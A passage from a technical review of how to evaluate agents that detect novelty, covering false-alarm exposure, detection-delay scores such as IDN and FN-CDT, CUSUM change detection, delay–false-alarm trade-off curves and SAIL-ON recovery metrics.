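| 20 | 18.2% | 81.8% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 60.5% |

Even within Pinto and colleagues' range, the expected WDT of such an agent nearly doubles as the number of normal levels rises from 10 to 20. Detection also depends on the length of the novel phase. An agent with a 2% chance of noticing the change on each novel level will notice it within 50 levels in 64% of trials, and within 100 levels in 87%.

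A false-alarm figure therefore means little unless the evaluator states the exposure, the number of normal instances the agent went through. Agent A's WDT of 16% on novelty 15 comes from trials with about 15 normal levels, while OTACON's highest false-positive share, 11%, comes from trials with about 40 normal days. Under the formula above, these correspond to false-alarm rates of about 1.2% per level and 0.3% per day. At that rate, Agent A would have raised a false alarm in about 37% of its trials if it had faced 40 normal levels.

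Researchers should also state whether a false-alarm rate is per reading or per trial. DDM can raise an alarm after any sensor reading, and a smart home produces between a few hundred and just over 1,000 readings a day. Over forty days with 500 readings each, DDM has 20,000 chances to raise a false alarm. To keep false alarms to 10% of trials, it could raise only about one per 190,000 readings. With its default settings, DDM starts looking for changes after 30 readings, and it raised a false alarm in every trial. Holder and colleagues raised the minimum to 10,000 readings, which prevents alarms for roughly the first ten days or more, and also made DDM less sensitive. It still raised false alarms in at least 75% of the trials for every type of novelty.

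A report of zero false alarms needs to include the number of games played without novelty. Peng and colleagues report no false positives when the evaluators injected no novelty. An agent with a 1% chance of a false alarm per game would have an 82% chance of raising none over 20 games, but only a 13% chance over 200.

Control trials let the evaluator make the exposure as long as needed without lengthening every novelty trial. Similarly, the 2023 paper *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* tests for false positives in the original training environment.

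Research on data streams usually reports false alarms as a rate. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) divides the number of false alarms by the total number of instances and scales the result to a chosen unit of time. For SAIL-ON's trials, the evaluator should divide by the normal instances only, since an alarm can't be false once the novelty has arrived. Three false alarms in 15 normal levels give a rate of 20%, but if 100 novel levels follow, dividing by all 115 levels lowers the rate to 2.6%.

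Exposure is one of several test features that can change the scores. Gaudreault (2026), in *Detecting Novel Concepts in Data Streams*, found that often-overlooked characteristics of a data stream substantially affect how well novelty detectors perform, which makes it hard to compare studies fairly. Gaudreault and Branco (2025), in *Prioritizing the Essential*, recommend reporting these characteristics alongside the scores.

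### One alarm or twenty

WDT is the same whether an agent raises one false alarm in a trial or twenty. Pinto and colleagues intended this, and they regard all false alarms as equally bad. An agent that declares novelty too early cannot know how many normal instances are still to come, so they see no reason to score an alarm just before the change better than one at the start.

This makes sense if the first declaration commits the agent to a response. OTACON, for example, may then retrain on data from after the supposed change. It makes less sense if a person has to investigate each alarm, because twenty alarms then require twenty investigations. Frequent false alarms also cause unnecessary model updates and reduce trust, according to the 2026 drift-detection framework.

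Counting the instances labelled as novel doesn't solve the problem. Suppose three agents each face 20 normal games:

| Agent's behaviour | Games labelled novel | Separate alarms | False-positive trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declares novelty at game 12, withdraws it at game 13 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Declares novelty at game 1 and keeps to it | 20 | 1 | Yes |
| Declares novelty at every second game | 10 | 10 | Yes |

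Suppose two agents each play 20 games that contain no novelty. One declares novelty in the first game and never retracts it, which produces 20 wrong labels from a single false alarm. The other declares novelty in every second game, which produces 10 wrong labels from ten separate false alarms. An evaluator can tell these agents apart by recording both the number of wrong labels and the number of separate alarms.

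Holder and colleagues' software also computes the percentage of normal episodes that the agent labels correctly. In drift detection, the 2026 framework counts several alarms within one acceptable detection window as a single detection. In *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026) include repeated alarms in their benchmark and score a detector's stability separately from its accuracy and timeliness.

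### Detectors that flicker

An agent may also declare novelty after the change, withdraw it a few instances later and then declare it again. CDT doesn't reflect this, because it requires only one declaration in the novel phase. Pinto and colleagues assume that detection is consistent, meaning that the agent's probability crosses the threshold once and then stays above it.

Their own results suggest that Agent B broke this assumption. On novelty 8, it detected the change correctly in 54% of trials, on average after about 53 of the 100 novel levels. If it had kept to its declaration, it would have labelled the other 47 levels as novel in those trials, and its average recall would have been about 0.25. The reported recall is 0.04, so it must have labelled only about 7 of those 47 levels as novel. On novelty 14, its recall of 0.96 is what an agent that kept to its declaration would achieve. The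 CDT of 0.54 on novelty 8 counts the trials in which Agent B noticed the change, but a user who consulted it at the end of one would often have been told that nothing had changed.

For agents that switch back and forth between reporting novelty and not reporting it, Pinto and colleagues propose counting the trials in which the agent detects novelty both correctly and consistently. They define consistent detection as keeping the novelty probability above the threshold from the change until the end of the trial. Taken literally, this would fail any agent that needed even one novel instance to notice the change. The evaluator should instead measure consistency from the agent's first correct declaration.

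Even then, the rule is strict. An agent with a 98% chance of staying above the threshold on each later level has only a 30% chance of doing so for 60 levels in a row. It would usually fail because of one or two lapses, and would fail more often in longer trials. A more forgiving rule could require the agent to declare novelty on at least 90% of the instances after its first correct declaration. Evaluators should set that percentage before seeing the results and report ordinary CDT alongside it.

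### Telling agents that exactly one change will come

Whether a flicker is a fault depends partly on what the agent knows. In Pinto and colleagues' trials, the agents know that the world will change exactly once, so an agent that is sure of its detection has no reason to withdraw it. An agent that doesn't know this might reasonably suspect that the world has changed back.

The information also affects how much evidence the agent needs. Suppose it is halfway through the possible switch points, all equally likely, and has seen evidence that is three times as likely if the world has changed as if it hasn't. If every trial contains a change, this evidence raises the probability that the change has already happened from 50% to 75%. If half of all trials contain no change, the same evidence raises it from 25% to 50%. With a threshold of 60%, the agent would declare novelty only in the first case.

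An agent that has been told a change will come can also guess late, like the clock agent, and turn a miss into a correct detection without having noticed anything. The smart-home agents had no such assurance, so their guesses could always be wrong. An agent's CDT under one condition is therefore a poor guide to its CDT under the other.

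## Measuring detection delay and weighing it against false alarms

Two agents can both have a CDT of 100% even if one notices the change after two games and the other after ninety. Evaluators therefore also measure detection delay, usually as the number of novel instances that pass before the agent declares novelty. Delay scores are easy to misread because the usual formulas leave out every trial in which the agent missed the change, and because an agent can shorten its delay by raising more false alarms.

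### Three delay scores

SAIL-ON's own score is FN-CDT, the average number of false negatives in correctly detected trials. The software documentation from DARPA SAIL-ON defines it as:

FN-CDT = (novel instances labelled normal in correctly detected trials) ÷ (correctly detected trials)

If the agent has no correctly detected trials, the score is "N/A". Pinto and colleagues instead use the number of instances to detect novelty (IDN), and Gamage and colleagues use detection delay (DD) in NovPhy. All three scores are averages over correctly detected trials, but they count different things within each trial:

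| Score | What it counts | Best value |
|---|---|---|
| FN-CDT | Every novel instance that the agent labels normal | 0 |
| IDN | Novel instances before the first correct declaration | 0 |
| DD | The same as IDN, plus the instance in which the agent declares novelty | 1 |

Suppose the novelty starts at game 21, and the agent declares it at game 24 and never withdraws the declaration. Its FN-CDT and IDN are both 3, and its DD is 4. If the agent instead withdraws the declaration at game 25 and makes it again permanently at game 31, IDN and DD stay the same, but FN-CDT rises to 9 because the agent also mislabelled games 25 to 30.

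IDN and FN-CDT can differ greatly. On novelty 8, Pinto and colleagues' Agent B kept withdrawing its declarations. Its IDN was 52.89, but its FN-CDT would be about 93, because it labelled only about 7 of the 100 novel levels correctly per detected trial. IDN is the better measure of how soon the first warning came, because FN-CDT mixes that delay with the withdrawals, which the evaluator can score separately.

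Readers can convert between the other two scores by subtracting 1 from DD. In NovPhy, the human players had a DD of 1.07, so they missed an average of 0.07 novel tasks before noticing the change. But their trials contained only four novel tasks, while the agents' trials contained 40. A person who needed ten tasks would have counted as a miss, and the human DD could not exceed 4. This limit has little effect here because the players detected the novelty correctly in 96% of trials, but the same design would understate the delay of a slower group.

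### What to count, and from when

An instance can be a single image or an entire game of Monopoly. If the agent reports once per game, its IDN is 0 whether it noticed the novelty on the first turn or the last. Counting the agent's actions would show the difference.

Delays that are equal in data points can differ widely in seconds. Puccetti and Ceccarelli (2025), in *On detection latencies of network intrusion detectors*, measure how long detectors take to notice an attack on a computer system, using both units. In one of their datasets, a flooding attack produces about 710 data points per second, while an attack that maps the network produces about 63. A delay of 630 data points therefore lasts under a second in the flooding attack and about ten seconds in the mapping attack. Evaluators should choose the unit in which harm builds up, which is turns for an agent that loses money on every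 turn and probably seconds for a system under attack.

Evaluators also have to decide when the delay begins. All three scores measure it from when the novelty enters the world, even if the agent can't yet see any sign of it. In NovPhy, three novelties, such as a stronger upward force from the air turbulence, are invisible until the player interacts with them. The human DD was 1.12 to 1.19 for these three and 1.00 to 1.05 for the other five. If a new Monopoly rule first comes into play in the fourth novel game, an agent that declares novelty in that game has an IDN of 3, although it could not have detected the rule sooner. An evaluator who records when the novelty first has a visible effect can separate the wait for evidence from the agent's slowness to respond to it.

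### The bias from leaving out misses

An agent that misses the difficult novelties can have a better delay score than one that detects them late. Suppose two agents each face 100 trials with 100 novel instances per trial, and neither raises a false alarm or withdraws a declaration:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Trials detected after 2 instances | 50 | 50 |
| Trials detected after 20 instances | 0 | 50 |
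| Trials missed | 50 | 0 |
| CDT | 50% | 100% |
| FN-CDT | 2 | 11 |
| Average delay, counting each miss as 100 | 51 | 11 |

Suppose B also takes 2 instances in the trials where A detects the change. B is then never slower than A, and it detects the change in every trial that A misses. Its FN-CDT is still more than five times as high, because the average includes B's 50 late detections but leaves out A's 50 misses. B could improve its FN-CDT from 11 to 2 by not reporting any change that it had failed to detect within two instances.

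The NovPhy results show the same effect. The Pig Shooter agent had the lowest DD of the agents tested, about 5 tasks, but it correctly detected the novelty in only about 15% of trials. Datalab had a DD of about 8 tasks and correctly detected the novelty in about 45% of trials. If every trial without a correct detection counts as 40 tasks, the average delay rises to about 35 tasks for Pig Shooter and 26 for Datalab. Gamage and colleagues explain that Pig Shooter always acts in much the same way, so when it does detect the novelty, it does so quickly.

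A delay score can also be based on very few detections. When Gamage and colleagues moved the slingshot to the other side of the level, the agent that shoots at random had a DD of 4.00, far better than its 12.79 to 19.59 on the other novelties. But its CDT was 0.01, or about two detections in 200 trials.

In Puccetti and Ceccarelli's main comparison of detectors, Isolation Forest took 2.2 seconds on average and XGBoost took 6.8, but Isolation Forest detected only 17.8% of the attacks while XGBoost detected 50%. The results for individual attacks are more informative. On one flooding attack, Isolation Forest was both faster and more sensitive, detecting 74% after 2.6 seconds against XGBoost's 69% after 12.9. On the network-mapping attack, Isolation Forest detected nothing, while XGBoost detected every case after about 10 seconds, which raised its average delay.

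Pinto and colleagues recognise that an agent with a low CDT and a low IDN is hard to compare with one that has a high CDT and a high IDN. They generally prefer the second because its speed could improve later. A more direct reason to prefer it is that a miss is itself a long delay. In their results, Agent A had an IDN of 31.59 on novelty 18 and Agent B had an IDN of 39.19 on novelty 7, so A looks about 8 levels faster. But if each miss counts as 100 levels and the few trials with false alarms are left out, the average delay is about 69 levels for A and 54 for B.

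### Delay curves and survival estimates

Research on disease surveillance has the same problem with undetected outbreaks. *Disease surveillance using a hidden Markov model* reports an "adjusted timeliness" that gives every undetected outbreak a delay of 28 days. In a novelty trial, the natural delay to assign when the agent misses the novelty is the number of novel instances, since the agent still hadn't detected the change when the trial ended. Statisticians call the resulting average a restricted mean because each delay is cut off at a fixed limit.

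The limit affects the size of the score. With a limit of 40 instead of 100, Agent A's average in the example above falls from 51 to 21. Agent B still scores better at any limit above 20, but evaluators should state the limit and use the same one for every agent.

A delay curve shows, for each number of instances *k*, the share of trials in which the agent had detected the novelty within *k* instances, so it doesn't require choosing a single value for a miss. Agent A's curve jumps to 50% at 2 instances and stays there. Agent B's curve makes the same jump and then reaches 100% at 20. The restricted mean is the area between the curve and the 100% line. For A, the novelty is undetected in all trials for the first 2 instances and in half of them for the next 98, which gives 2 + 49 = 51.

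The evaluator also has to decide how to count trials with false alarms. If the evaluator keeps them in the total as trials without a correct detection, the curve ends at the agent's CDT. If the evaluator leaves them out, the curve shows only how quickly the agent detected the novelty in trials where it raised no false alarm beforehand.

If trials differ in length, the evaluator should use a survival estimate. Medical researchers developed these estimates for studies that end while some patients are still alive, when all they know is that those patients survived at least a certain time. A missed novelty is similar, because the agent might have detected it in a longer trial. The usual method is the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which recalculates the share of novelties still undetected each time one is detected, using only the trials still running at that point.

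Suppose an evaluator runs five trials with 20 novel instances and five with 40. The agent detects the novelty after 10 instances in two trials of each length, and after 30 instances in one of the long trials. It therefore detects the novelty in 5 of the 10 trials, but three of the misses come from short trials, which provide no evidence about instances 21 to 40. After 10 instances, the novelty is undetected in 60% of the trials. At instance 30, the agent detects it in one of the three long trials that had no earlier detection, so the estimated undetected share falls by a third, to 40%. The estimated chance of detection within 40 instances is therefore 60%, compared with the raw rate of 50%. This method assumes that a trial's length is unrelated to the agent's performance, so it fails if the evaluator stops trials early when the agent seems to be doing badly.

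An agent can have a short average delay and still detect some changes too late. In one of Puccetti and Ceccarelli's datasets, the system is assumed to fail five seconds after an error begins, so the useful figure is the share of errors detected within five seconds. In other cases, the harm grows with each step of delay. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) describes a penalty of (β^*d* − 1) ÷ (β − 1) for a delay of *d*, where β is greater than 1. With β = 1.1, an agent that always takes 11 instances to detect a change has a penalty of 18.5. An agent that takes 2 instances half the time and 20 the other half has the same average delay but an average penalty of 29.7.

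### CUSUM, step by step

Statisticians have studied the balance between delay and false alarms since the 1920s, when factories began to monitor the quality of their products. Walter Shewhart's early method raises an alarm when the latest measurement falls outside fixed limits. It ignores earlier measurements, so it can be slow to detect a small change. In 1954, E. S. Page proposed the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which adds up the evidence over time.

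CUSUM compares two probability distributions, one for normal data and one for data after the change. For each observation, it calculates the log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of how much more probable the observation is under the changed distribution than under the normal one. This is positive when the observation points to a change and negative when it doesn't. CUSUM adds the ratio to a running total and resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative:

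*W*ₙ = max(0, *W*ₙ₋₁ + log-likelihood ratio of observation *n*)

It raises an alarm when *W* passes a threshold *b*. The reset prevents a long normal period from building up a large negative total, which later evidence of a change would first have to cancel out.

For example, suppose an agent monitors how wrong its predictions are, on a scale where normal errors have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the novelty raises the mean to 1. The log-likelihood ratio is then simply the observation minus 0.5. In this made-up sequence, the change comes at observation 5 and the threshold is 4:

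| Observation | Value | Value − 0.5 | Running total *W* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.6 | −1.1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 4 | −0.3 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 5 (change) | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| 7 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 8 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 3.4 |
| 9 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 4.7 (alarm) |

None of these values is extreme enough to be convincing alone, but together they trigger an alarm at the fifth changed observation. The IDN is 4 and the DD is 5.

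A lower threshold gives faster detection but more false alarms. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, show a run in which the mean rises by only a tenth of a standard deviation at observation 500, too little to see in a plot of the data. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM detects the change 60 observations later. With a threshold of 1, it raises a false alarm at observation 112. The delay of 60 was lucky. The average delay with a threshold of 2 is roughly 200, so evaluators need many trials to measure delay.

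### Average run length and the best possible delay

The standard measure of false alarms in this field is the average run length (ARL), the average number of observations before an alarm when nothing has changed. CUSUM's ARL is at least *e*^*b*, so setting the threshold *b* to the natural logarithm of the desired ARL guarantees at least that ARL. This choice is conservative because the true ARL can be much higher than the bound. In the example above, a threshold of 4 guarantees an ARL of only about 55, but the true figure is about 340.

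Xie and colleagues note that the time to a false alarm roughly follows an exponential distribution, so an evaluator can convert an ARL into the share of trials that contain a false positive. With *m* normal instances per trial, that share is about 1 − *e*^(−*m*/ARL). To keep the share below 5% with 50 normal instances, the agent needs an ARL above about 975.

Theorists then ask which detector has the shortest delay for a given level of false alarms. There are three main ways to define the delay:

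- Gary Lorden's criterion (1971) takes the worst case over both the time of the change and the data that came before it.
- Moshe Pollak's criterion (1985) takes the worst time for the change but averages over the earlier data, leaving out runs that already had a false alarm.
- Albert Shiryaev's criterion (1960s) treats the time of the change as random with known probabilities. It minimises the average delay while limiting the probability of an alarm before the change.

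Pollak's and Shiryaev's criteria fit novelty trials better than Lorden's. Pollak's measure assumes that whatever causes the change is independent of the observations, as *A Numerical Approach to Performance Analysis of Quickest Change-Point Detection Procedures* (2009) points out. That assumption holds when the evaluator draws the switch point before the trial. Like Pollak's measure, IDN leaves out trials with false alarms, but Pollak's detector keeps running until it raises an alarm, so it has no misses to leave out.

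Shiryaev's false-alarm probability is the expected share of false-positive trials. If the novelty has the same small chance of starting at every instance, the best detector under this criterion calculates the probability that the novelty has already started and raises an alarm when that probability passes a threshold. A threshold of 95% limits false-positive trials to an expected 5%. SAIL-ON's image agents and Pinto and colleagues' Angry Birds agents also report this kind of probability, but the threshold guarantees the 5% limit only if the probabilities are accurate.

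Lorden proved that CUSUM comes close to the best possible delay when the required ARL is very long. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Lorden's work, describes this as the first such result for this kind of worst-case problem. In 1986, George Moustakides proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal under Lorden's criterion if the observations are independent and both distributions are known.

The theory also gives a simple approximation for the best delay:

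delay ≈ ln(ARL) ÷ *D*

Here *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the changed distribution from the normal one. It is the average log-likelihood ratio after the change, or how much evidence each observation adds to CUSUM on average. If the mean shifts by μ standard deviations and nothing else changes, *D* is μ²/2.

For a shift of one standard deviation, *D* is 0.5. With an ARL of 10,000, the delay is 9.21 ÷ 0.5, or about 18 instances. The approximation is most accurate for very long run lengths, and a more exact calculation for this case gives about 15. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds fewer than 5 instances to the delay, but halving the shift quadruples the delay to about 74 under the simple formula.

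The formula can show whether an agent is slow because it uses its evidence badly or because it has little evidence. The uninformed agents in NovPhy detect novelty by monitoring how often they pass. Suppose an agent passes 60% of normal levels and 40% of novel ones. The divergence is only 0.081, so even an ideal detector with an ARL of 1,000 that saw only passes and failures would need about 85 levels. If the pass rate on novel levels fell to 10%, it would need about 13. A player who can see the blocks could detect a new pink one from a single sighting, because pink blocks never appear in normal levels.

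In Halme and Koivunen's simulations, CUSUM and the other detectors were slowest to detect a change that came at the very start, because their running totals had not yet had time to rise above zero. Agents that work in a similar way may also look a little slower in trials with very few normal instances.

### When nobody knows what the change will look like

CUSUM is optimal only if the distribution after the change is known, and novelty evaluations deliberately withhold that distribution from the agent. *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (2026) calls the assumption of a single known distribution before the change and another after it "extremely oversimplified".

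If the type of change is known but its details are not, a detector can test many possibilities at once. The generalised likelihood ratio method uses whichever possible change best fits the data. The mixture method takes a weighted average over the possible changes. A third method estimates the new distribution from a recent window of observations and uses that estimate in CUSUM.

Not knowing the details makes detection slower. Halme and Koivunen give a lower limit on the worst-case delay when *K* features of the new distribution are unknown. For large ARLs, the ln(ARL) in the formula becomes approximately

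ln(ARL) + (*K*/2) × ln(ln(ARL)).

With an ARL of 10,000 and ten unknown features, the second term is about 11, which is larger than the first. For a change with a divergence of 0.5, the delay rises from about 18 instances to about 41. These figures are rough because the limit leaves out a constant that can matter at this scale.

Another approach is to prepare for the worst case. *Robust Quickest Change Detection with Cost-Efficient Experiment Design and Unknown Post-Change Model* (Lubenia and Banerjee, 2026) assumes the new distribution belongs to a known family and designs the detector for the member that is hardest to detect. The detector can also choose which experiment to run at each step, with a limit on how often it runs each one before the change. A game-playing agent makes a similar choice when it decides whether to use a turn to test a suspicious object.

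The guarantee covers only changes within the assumed family. That family can be very broad, as in the work on bounded means, where the normal data can be anything with a mean below a certain level and the changed data anything with a mean above it. An agent that monitored its average prediction error this way would be protected against any novelty that raised the average, but not against one that left it unchanged, for example by making some predictions worse and others better.

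Some detectors make no assumptions about the distribution before or after the change and only compare newer observations with older ones. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) shows why these detectors can't guarantee detection if only a fixed number of observations came before the change. As new observations accumulate, the old ones become a negligible part of the sample, and the data increasingly look as if they had always come from the new distribution. An agent that keeps updating its model of what is normal during a trial has a similar weakness. It needs to either detect the novelty before that model adapts to it or keep a fixed record of its training data for comparison.

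The assumption of independence is another problem, because an agent's actions affect what it sees next and its scores may improve as it learns. Xie and colleagues describe extensions of CUSUM to dependent data, but these still require a model of the data before and after the change. CUSUM is therefore most useful to evaluators as a benchmark that is given full details of the novelty. They can run it on the same evidence as the agent, at the same false alarm rate, to see how much of the agent's delay was avoidable.

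### Plotting delay against false alarms

A single pair of scores describes an agent at only one alarm threshold. To show the whole trade-off, evaluators can draw an activity monitoring operating characteristic (AMOC) curve, which Tom Fawcett and Foster Provost introduced in 1999. *A Bayesian approach for detecting a disease that is not being modeled* describes it as a plot of the expected time to detection against the false-positive rate, with one point for each threshold.

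For an ideal CUSUM detector and a shift of one standard deviation, standard approximations give these points:

| Threshold | Average run length | False-positive trials with 30 normal instances | Average instances to detection, including the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 120 | 22% | 6.4 |
| 4 | 340 | 8% | 8.3 |
| 5 | 940 | 3% | 10.3 |
| 6 | 2,600 | 1% | 12.3 |
| 7.35 | 10,000 | 0.3% | 15.0 |

An evaluator who will accept false positives in 5% of trials would choose a threshold of 5, or a little lower. To get an agent's real curve, the evaluator runs trials and records the agent's probability of novelty at every instance, then calculates the share of false-positive trials and the restricted mean delay at a range of thresholds. The evaluator should choose the threshold on one set of trials and report the scores from another, since a threshold that suits one set by luck will do worse on the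 next.

*Can long-term historical data from electronic medical records improve surveillance for epidemics* describes a way to avoid crediting a detector for alarms it would have raised anyway. Its software adds a simulated epidemic, starting in a different week each time, to real health records and runs the detector on the records with and without the epidemic. An alarm counts as true only if the detector raises it with the epidemic and not without it. In a simulated game, an evaluator could similarly run each trial twice from the same random seed, once with the novelty and once without.

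Two agents are easiest to compare at the same rate of false alarms. *Applying cusum-based methods for the detection of outbreaks of Ross River virus* sets each detector's cut-off to give a false-alarm rate of about 0.005 per day, or one in roughly six months, and then repeats the comparison at 0.001. If one agent's curve of delay against false-alarm rate is lower throughout, that agent is faster at every rate. *Epidemic Surveillance Using an Electronic Medical Record* compared two sets of diagnostic codes for identifying respiratory infections and found that one was faster at every rate. If the curves cross, the better agent depends on how many false alarms the user can tolerate.

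Puccetti and Ceccarelli also recommend fixing the false-positive rate first and then measuring the delay. Starting from a target delay can make a detector look worse than it is. Suppose the target is 10 seconds and the evaluator picks the highest threshold that the detector's confidence has reached by then. If the confidence rises in jumps, it may have reached that threshold after 4 seconds. The evaluator would report a delay of 10 seconds, even though the detector needs only 4 at the same false-positive rate.

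Some researchers reduce the trade-off to one number. *Using decision fusion methods to improve outbreak detection in disease surveillance* weights timeliness by accuracy because a fast false alarm has little value. Its methods for combining several detectors were slightly slower than the individual detectors, but with this weighting they did about as well as CUSUM, the fastest of them. The trade-off curve is still more useful to someone who would weight delay and false alarms differently.

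Pinto and colleagues decided against AMOC curves because AMOC uses the rate of false alarms, while they only want to know whether a trial contains any. They also rejected the CUSUM chart as a measure because it detects shifts in a mean, while their protocol uses a threshold that the agent supplies. Plotting delay against the share of false-positive trials, as in the table above, easily meets their objection to AMOC. The false-alarm rate is more informative when each false alarm does further harm, and Provost (2001), in *Activity Monitoring*, recommends calculating it per unit of time.

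A more serious difficulty is that declaring novelty may change what the agent does next. Suppose an agent declares novelty when its estimated probability of novelty reaches 70%, and then starts to explore. The evaluator can still use the record to find when the estimate passed 50%, because that happened no later than the declaration. But the record can't show when the estimate would have passed 90% if the agent had not started to explore. To test higher thresholds, the evaluator has to run the trials again.

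AMOC studies also differ in how they treat early alarms. The Bayesian disease paper gives a run a delay of zero if the first alarm came before the outbreak, while Pinto and colleagues leave such trials out of the average. An agent that raises alarms very often will therefore have a delay close to zero under the first rule and a delay based on only the few trials without an early alarm under the second. Either rule can work if the other axis shows false alarms, but curves drawn under different rules are not comparable.

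### Agents that wait before declaring

An agent that suspects a change is often right to wait for more evidence before declaring it. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of seeing something suspicious in each normal instance and a 50% chance in each novel one. If it declares novelty at the first suspicious instance, it will raise a false alarm in 45% of trials with 30 normal instances and miss one novel instance on average. If it waits for two suspicious instances in a row, it will raise a false alarm in only about 1% of those trials and miss five novel instances on average. In most uses, the drop in false alarms is worth the four extra instances of delay.

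Other agents wait for reasons unrelated to the evidence. The clock agent, for example, waits until the switch must have happened. IDN and DD penalise this agent because they rise by one for every instance of waiting, whatever the reason. But they don't penalise an agent that never declares novelty in difficult trials, because those trials drop out of the average. A restricted mean penalises both agents.

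The smart-home evaluators added a second penalty by withholding feedback until the agent declared novelty. The size of this penalty depends on how much the agent can learn from the feedback, and there is no penalty if the novelty does not affect accuracy. Suppose a novelty lowers an agent's accuracy from 80% to 50%, and the agent returns to 80% a fixed time after it starts to receive feedback. If it declares novelty 10 days later, it spends 10 more days at 50%, which lowers its average accuracy over a 160-day novel phase by about 1.9 percentage points. A designer might accept that loss in exchange for fewer false alarms, and an evaluator who scored only the last days of the trial would not see it.

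The penalty also falls on agents that have good reason to wait. An agent that needs two suspicious days in a row gets its feedback later than one that guesses after the first, even though its declarations are far more reliable. Evaluators who want to measure caution separately can look at the agent's probabilities. If the probabilities rise soon after the change but stay below the threshold for another ten instances, the agent noticed early and waited. Because an agent could report low probabilities on purpose, its behaviour is better evidence. If an agent starts aiming at the pink block in the second novel level but doesn't declare novelty until the twelfth, it probably noticed the block early.

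## Measuring how far performance recovers

An agent can detect a novelty quickly and still fail to cope with it. In Pinto and colleagues' experiment, Agent A correctly detected novelty 15 in most trials but scored almost nothing on the novel levels. Evaluators therefore score recovery separately by comparing the agent's task performance after the change with a reference, such as the baseline agent's performance, and the result depends heavily on which reference they choose.

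### SAIL-ON's recovery scores

SAIL-ON used two comparisons. Novelty reaction performance (NRP) compares the agent after the change with the baseline agent before it. Performance task improvement (PTI) compares the two agents after the change. Holder and colleagues define them as:

NRP = agent's post-novelty performance ÷ baseline's pre-novelty performance

PTI = agent's post-novelty performance ÷ (agent's + baseline's post-novelty performance)

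Performance can be any task score, such as accuracy or the share of games won. An NRP of 1 means the agent does as well in the changed world as the baseline did in the normal one. A PTI of 0.5 means the agent and the baseline do equally well in the changed world.

These scores cover different parts of the novel phase. The overall scores, ONRP and OPTI, use every novel instance. The initial scores, INRP and IPTI, use the first 10%, and the asymptotic score, APTI, uses the last 10%, when the agent has had the most time to learn. Pinto and colleagues propose asymptotic novelty reaction performance (ANRP), which is calculated the same way as APTI, and double-ended novelty reaction performance (DNRP), which compares the agent's last novel instances with its first.

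Suppose the baseline wins 80% of normal games and a steady 40% of novel ones. The agent wins 40% of the novel games in the first window, 72% in the last and 60% overall.

| Score | Question | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ONRP | How does the agent compare with normal performance over the whole novel phase? | 0.60 ÷ 0.80 | 0.75 |
| INRP | How does it compare with normal performance just after the change? | 0.40 ÷ 0.80 | 0.50 |
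| OPTI | Does it beat the baseline over the whole novel phase? | 0.60 ÷ (0.60 + 0.40) | 0.60 |
| IPTI | Does it beat the baseline just after the change? | 0.40 ÷ (0.40 + 0.40) | 0.50 |
| APTI, ANRP | Does it beat the baseline by the end? | 0.72 ÷ (0.72 + 0.40) | 0.64 |
| DNRP | Does it improve during the novel phase? | 0.72 ÷ (0.40 + 0.72) | 0.64 |

The agent started with the same score as the baseline, improved, and finished well ahead. DNRP equals APTI here only because the agent and baseline had the same starting score.

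Since PTI is a share, it makes large advantages look small. An agent that scores twice as much as the baseline has a PTI of 0.67, and one that scores nine times as much has 0.90. Dividing PTI by 1 − PTI gives the ratio of the agent's score to the baseline's, so the APTI of 0.64 means the agent finished with 1.8 times the baseline's score.

The initial scores mostly measure robustness, because the agent has had little time to learn, though it has more time in longer trials. Suppose an agent wins 40% of its first five novel games and 80% of all later ones. If the trial has 100 novel games, the first window covers ten of them, and DNRP is 0.57. If the trial has 500, the first window covers 50, and DNRP falls to 0.51, as if the agent had hardly needed to adapt.

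### Conflicting definitions

Holder and colleagues' set has no score that compares the agent's final performance with normal performance, although many readers would understand "recovery" to mean exactly that. In the example, this figure would be 0.72 ÷ 0.80, or 0.90. The software documentation from DARPA SAIL-ON does define such a score, but it calls the score NRP. Other definitions conflict as well:

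| Score | Source | Calculation | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRP | Holder and colleagues | Agent's overall score ÷ baseline's normal score | 0.75 |
| NRP | DARPA SAIL-ON | Agent's final score ÷ baseline's normal score | 0.90 |
| NRP | Pinto and colleagues | Agent's overall score ÷ (that score + baseline's normal score) | 0.43 |
| APTI | Holder and colleagues | Agent's final score ÷ (agent's + baseline's final scores) | 0.64 |
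| APTI | DARPA SAIL-ON | Agent's final score ÷ baseline's final score | 1.8 |

Mistaking a share for a ratio can reverse the conclusion. An NRP of 0.75 means that the agent performs 25% below the baseline's normal level if NRP is a plain ratio, but at three times that level if it is a share.

Readers can convert a ratio r into a share by computing r / (1 + r), but this is exact only within a single trial. For example, ratios of 0.5 and 2 in two trials average 1.25, so the agent appears to be above the normal level. The corresponding shares of 0.33 and 0.67 average 0.50, so it appears to be exactly at that level.

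The final window also varies. Holder and colleagues use the last 10% of novel instances. A note in the DARPA SAIL-ON documentation specifies the last 100 instances, but the documentation's formula for APTI uses a window whose width depends on the domain. Pinto and colleagues' trials have 100 novel levels, so a 100-instance window would cover the whole novel phase and the "asymptotic" score would measure overall performance. A NovPhy trial has at most 80 tasks, too few to fill that window. An evaluator should publish the formula and the number of instances in each window along with the score.

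### Dependence on the baseline

A weak baseline inflates PTI. If the agent wins 60% of novel games, its PTI depends on the baseline as follows:

| Baseline's win rate on novel games | PTI |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.10 | 0.86 |
| 0.00 | 1.00 |

In the last row, any agent that won even a single game would also have a PTI of 1.00.

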